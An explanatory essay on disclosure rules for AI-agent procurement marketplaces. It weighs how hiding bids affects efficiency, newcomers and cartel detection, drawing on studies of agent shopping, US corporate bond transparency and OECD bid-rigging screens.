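Sealed bids can be more wasteful when a supplier's cost for one order depends on whether it wins another. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals, North and South, each need a delivery. Supplier A could serve either for $5,000, or both for $7,000 by using one truck. B could serve North for $4,000, and C could serve South for $4,500. The cheapest arrangement is for A to serve both.

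If the hospitals hold separate sealed auctions, A might ask $4,200 for each delivery. If B asks $4,100 for North and C asks $4,600 for South, A wins only South and loses $800. The two deliveries then cost the suppliers $9,000 instead of $7,000. If A were cautious, it would ask at least $5,000 for each delivery and lose both auctions, and the deliveries would cost the suppliers $8,500.

In an open auction, A can watch both prices fall and judge whether it is likely to win both deliveries. This reduces A's risk but doesn't remove it, because A could still stop bidding on one delivery after bidding below $5,000 for the other.

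Sealed package bids are a better solution. A offers to serve both hospitals for $8,000, and the operator picks the cheapest combination of offers. A can't end up with only one delivery, and no supplier has to see another's price. The OECD recommends allowing bids on combinations whenever possible. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, from three with two deliveries to 1,023 with ten and more than a million with 20. An agent could price many more of these than a sales manager could, but the operator would still need to limit the number or find a shorter way for suppliers to describe their costs.

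With package bids, showing prices only to the operator and the buyer avoids most of this loss. Showing them only to a regulator does not help A.

### Buyers who can't compare offers

If an operator hides prices from everyone, buyers may miss the best deal. Showing offers only to buyers solves this in principle, but buyers' agents still have to compare them well.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft-led study, tested this in simulated markets for restaurant meals and building contractors. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers among 300 businesses, each represented by its own agent. A customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a taco plate and live music, and an order that lacked any of them was worth nothing. Each customer's gain was

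value of a suitable order (or zero) − price paid,

with the value set at twice the average price of the items.

When the shopping agents were given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible total gain. They did better than customers who knew which businesses were suitable but did not know their prices and chose among them at random. When the agents had to search for businesses themselves, the better models still did better than customers who knew every price but not the amenities. In this market, hiding information about quality would therefore do more harm than hiding prices. A customer who pays the average price for a suitable meal still gains as much as they pay, while one who buys an unsuitable meal loses the whole price.

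When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with agents running on GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. They also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by charging less.

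These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well search better. The experiment also didn't hide prices from some buyers and show them to others, so it can't measure how much hiding them reduces efficiency. But it does show that an operator can't assume buyers will make good use of all the information they get. The operator could filter out businesses that can't meet the buyer's needs, and could collect offers for a minute and deliver them together so that none arrives first.

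Sellers may still gain access to a buyers-only feed by posing as buyers, as they can with published retail prices. Showing offers only to regulators would leave buyers unable to compare offers.

### The cost of trading without public prices

The US corporate bond market offers a rare before-and-after measure of what hidden prices cost. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) describes how investors used to trade through dealers, who quoted prices to professionals mostly by telephone, and nobody published the prices of completed trades. In July 2002, dealers had to start reporting their trades to a system called TRACE, which made prices public.

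*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) estimated that institutional investors' trading costs then fell by about 50%. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, which covers the whole corporate bond market, also found lower costs for all types of bond, but the reductions were smaller. The largest was 22.9%, for high-yield bonds, which come from riskier companies.

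Trading in high-yield bonds also fell by 71.1%. Dealers may have become less willing to hold risky bonds once they earned less on each trade. Cheaper trading therefore has a drawback, because an investor who can't find a dealer doesn't benefit from a lower price.

The nearest equivalent in an agent marketplace is the clinic that negotiates privately for gloves. If it knew what other clinics had recently paid, it could recognise a poor offer. In the glove auction, the hospitals already see all five offers, so hiding the offers from suppliers shouldn't raise trading costs much.

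A price feed for buyers alone could preserve most of the benefit to the clinic, although buyers may reveal the figures to sellers when they bargain. The operator could reduce the harm from leaks by averaging prices over enough sellers to hide any single discount. Limiting the feed to buyers would be harder in a bond market, where the same investor may buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon. A feed for regulators alone wouldn't help the clinic bargain.

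### Newcomers learn more slowly

Hiding past bids puts newcomers at a disadvantage because established suppliers have their own records of which bids won. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations*, worked out how large this disadvantage can be for a bidder that learns what an item is worth only by winning it. An advertiser, for example, can't count the clicks on an ad it never showed.

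They measured how far a good learning program falls short of the best fixed bid in the worst case. The table applies their growth rates for this shortfall, ignoring constant factors, to a daily auction over a year and to a million ad auctions. It gives the shortfall as a share of the items' maximum possible value.

| What the bidder learns | Total shortfall after *T* auctions | 365 auctions | 1,000,000 auctions |
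|---|---|---|---|
| The best rival bid, whether it wins or loses | √*T* | 5% | 0.1% |
| The winning bid only | *T* to the power of 2/3 | 14% | 1% |

So the difference matters more in a daily procurement auction than in advertising, where a program soon has a million auctions to learn from. These are worst cases, and a language-model agent that starts with a reasonable estimate of prices should need fewer auctions to learn from.

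Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the better rule as revealing all bids, but the bidder in their model needs to know only the best rival bid. Telling bidders the minimum bid to win gives them that information, and doing so also restored competition in some simulated auctions. An operator can therefore avoid most of this cost without publishing the other losing bids or anyone's name. Showing bids only to buyers or regulators would not help, because the newcomer still wouldn't see them.

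Releasing Oklahoma's cost estimates also helped new contractors, who had typically known less than established ones and bid too aggressively, which exposed them to losses. De Silva, Kosmopoulou and Lamarche (2007), in *The Effect of Information on the Bidding and Survival of Entrants*, found that the release eliminated the difference in bidding caused by this lack of information. Newcomers that would have left relatively soon stayed 37% longer, and the median time newcomers kept bidding rose by about 68%.

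According to *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs*, reporting bond trades reduced the advantage of large dealers and active fund managers, who had seen more trades than anyone else. Issuing bonds also became cheaper for companies.

If an operator trying to prevent collusion hides so much information that newcomers give up, it could protect cartels, because new entrants threaten them.

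The operator might let newcomers test hypothetical bids against past auctions, but it would have to limit the number of tests. If bids can be any whole-cent price from $4 to $6, a supplier can find yesterday's winning price with at most eight yes-or-no answers.

### Losing the evidence of a cartel

Competition authorities look for cartels partly by running screens, which are statistical checks for suspicious bids. One warning sign on the OECD's list is a winning bid far from the rest, and another is losing bids that lie close together. Suppose the five glove suppliers ask these prices on two different days:

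| | Winning bid | Losing bids | Gap between the two lowest bids | Range of losing bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $4.31 | $4.38, $4.44, $4.57, $4.60 | 7 cents | 22 cents |
| Day 2 | $5.80 | $5.98, $5.99, $5.99, $6.00 | 18 cents | 2 cents |

On the second day, the gap between the winning bid and the closest losing bid is nine times the range of the losing bids, compared with about a third of the range on the first day. That would be consistent with a cartel in which four suppliers deliberately submitted losing bids. Nobody could run this check if they saw only the winning price.

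Other checks require knowing which supplier won each day. Suppose five suppliers win in the order A, B, C, D, E over five days, then in the same order over the next five. If each supplier were equally likely to win each day, the chance of that repeat would be one in 3,125. An operator that gives bidders a new alias every morning and keeps no record of who used it would destroy this evidence of collusion.

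The OECD's warning signs also include identical mistakes, bids from the same internet address, and bids that always arrive in the same order. These signs may be weaker evidence of collusion when the bidders are AI agents. Two honest suppliers that use the same model and cloud provider could easily submit similarly worded bids from similar addresses. An authority would need to know which software each agent runs on before treating such a match as evidence. Even with human bidders, the OECD warns that suspicious patterns are not proof of collusion.

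Showing the data only to regulators avoids most of this loss. The OECD advises buyers to keep all bids, including losing ones, in a database that only designated officials can open. It also recommends laws that let competition authorities request procurement data in a standard format. It advises against opening bids in public and against telling bidders who their rivals are or how many they have.

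This arrangement still keeps outsiders from seeing the bids. Researchers found the retaliation in the FCC's spectrum auctions because the FCC eventually published the bids. By contrast, Das and colleagues note that losing bids on India's e-NAM are very difficult to obtain. A losing supplier that suspects favouritism can't check the award either. More than half of the foreign bribery cases in an OECD study involved public contracts, and a corrupt official inside the buying organisation can help a cartel run smoothly. If only that official's colleagues can see the bids, secrecy may protect both the official and the cartel. An operator should therefore send the records to an independent auditor automatically rather than on request.

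Public buyers often can't choose secrecy, because the law requires them to publish awards or other contract details. The Oklahoma Statutes (2020), for example, say that a public agency's estimate of a project's cost is not confidential, so agencies there can't follow the OECD's advice to keep such figures private. The OECD accepts that buyers must meet their legal duties, but advises them to publish no more than the law requires. An operator that has to publish prices that help a cartel can still make collusion harder by holding larger, less frequent auctions. Private buyers have more freedom, so a marketplace that serves both may need separate disclosure rules for each.

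### How much efficiency is worth giving up

To decide whether to hide something, an operator has to compare a loss on every order with an overcharge that it might prevent on some of them. For buyers who need a fixed quantity, hiding is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of collusion × overcharge > efficiency loss,

with the overcharge and the loss both measured as a share of the competitive price, and with buyers bearing the whole loss.

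Bid rigging raises prices by 20% or more, according to Pachnou's (2026) slides on the OECD's work. The hospitals would pay about $40,000 a day for gloves at the competitive price, so a 20% overcharge would cost them $8,000 a day. If hiding losing bids reduced the share of days with collusion from 50% to 30%, it would save them an average of $1,600 a day. They should accept hiding the bids if the resulting waste is less than $1,600 a day, which is 4% of the competitive bill.

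The table shows how many percentage points hiding must take off the chance of collusion to break even.

| Efficiency loss | 10% overcharge | 20% overcharge | 50% overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 2% | 20 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 50 points | 25 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 100 points | 50 points | 20 points |

The last column applies if the glove suppliers succeed in charging $6 instead of $4.

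The answer changes if the operator also counts the suppliers' profits. Most of an overcharge is a transfer from hospitals to suppliers, and only the lost sales are waste. If a 20% overcharge led the hospitals to buy 1,000 fewer boxes a day, the waste would be about half the 80-cent overcharge on each of those boxes, or $400 a day. Reducing the chance of collusion by 20 points would then save only $80 a day, or 0.2% of the competitive bill. On that measure, even a small efficiency loss could outweigh the benefit.

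The hospitals' own losses seem to be the better measure for a marketplace that exists to buy for them. An operator that serves buyers and sellers equally has a harder choice, and should be more reluctant to use a rule that wastes a lot.

The least certain estimate is how much hiding information reduces collusion. For language-model agents, the closest evidence comes from Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, where hiding prices from one of two sellers lowered the average price by about 15% of the competitive price. If that result held in a real market, buyers would gain overall as long as the efficiency loss from hiding prices was smaller than the price reduction. But the experiment was small, and a test with another model was less encouraging.

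An operator doesn't need a precise estimate of how much hiding information reduces collusion if suppliers have little honest use for that information. Hiding the other glove bids from suppliers loses almost no useful information if the hospitals and an auditor can still see the losing bids and the operator still tells each supplier its minimum bid to win. Even a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of a 20% overcharge would save the hospitals an average of $80 a day.
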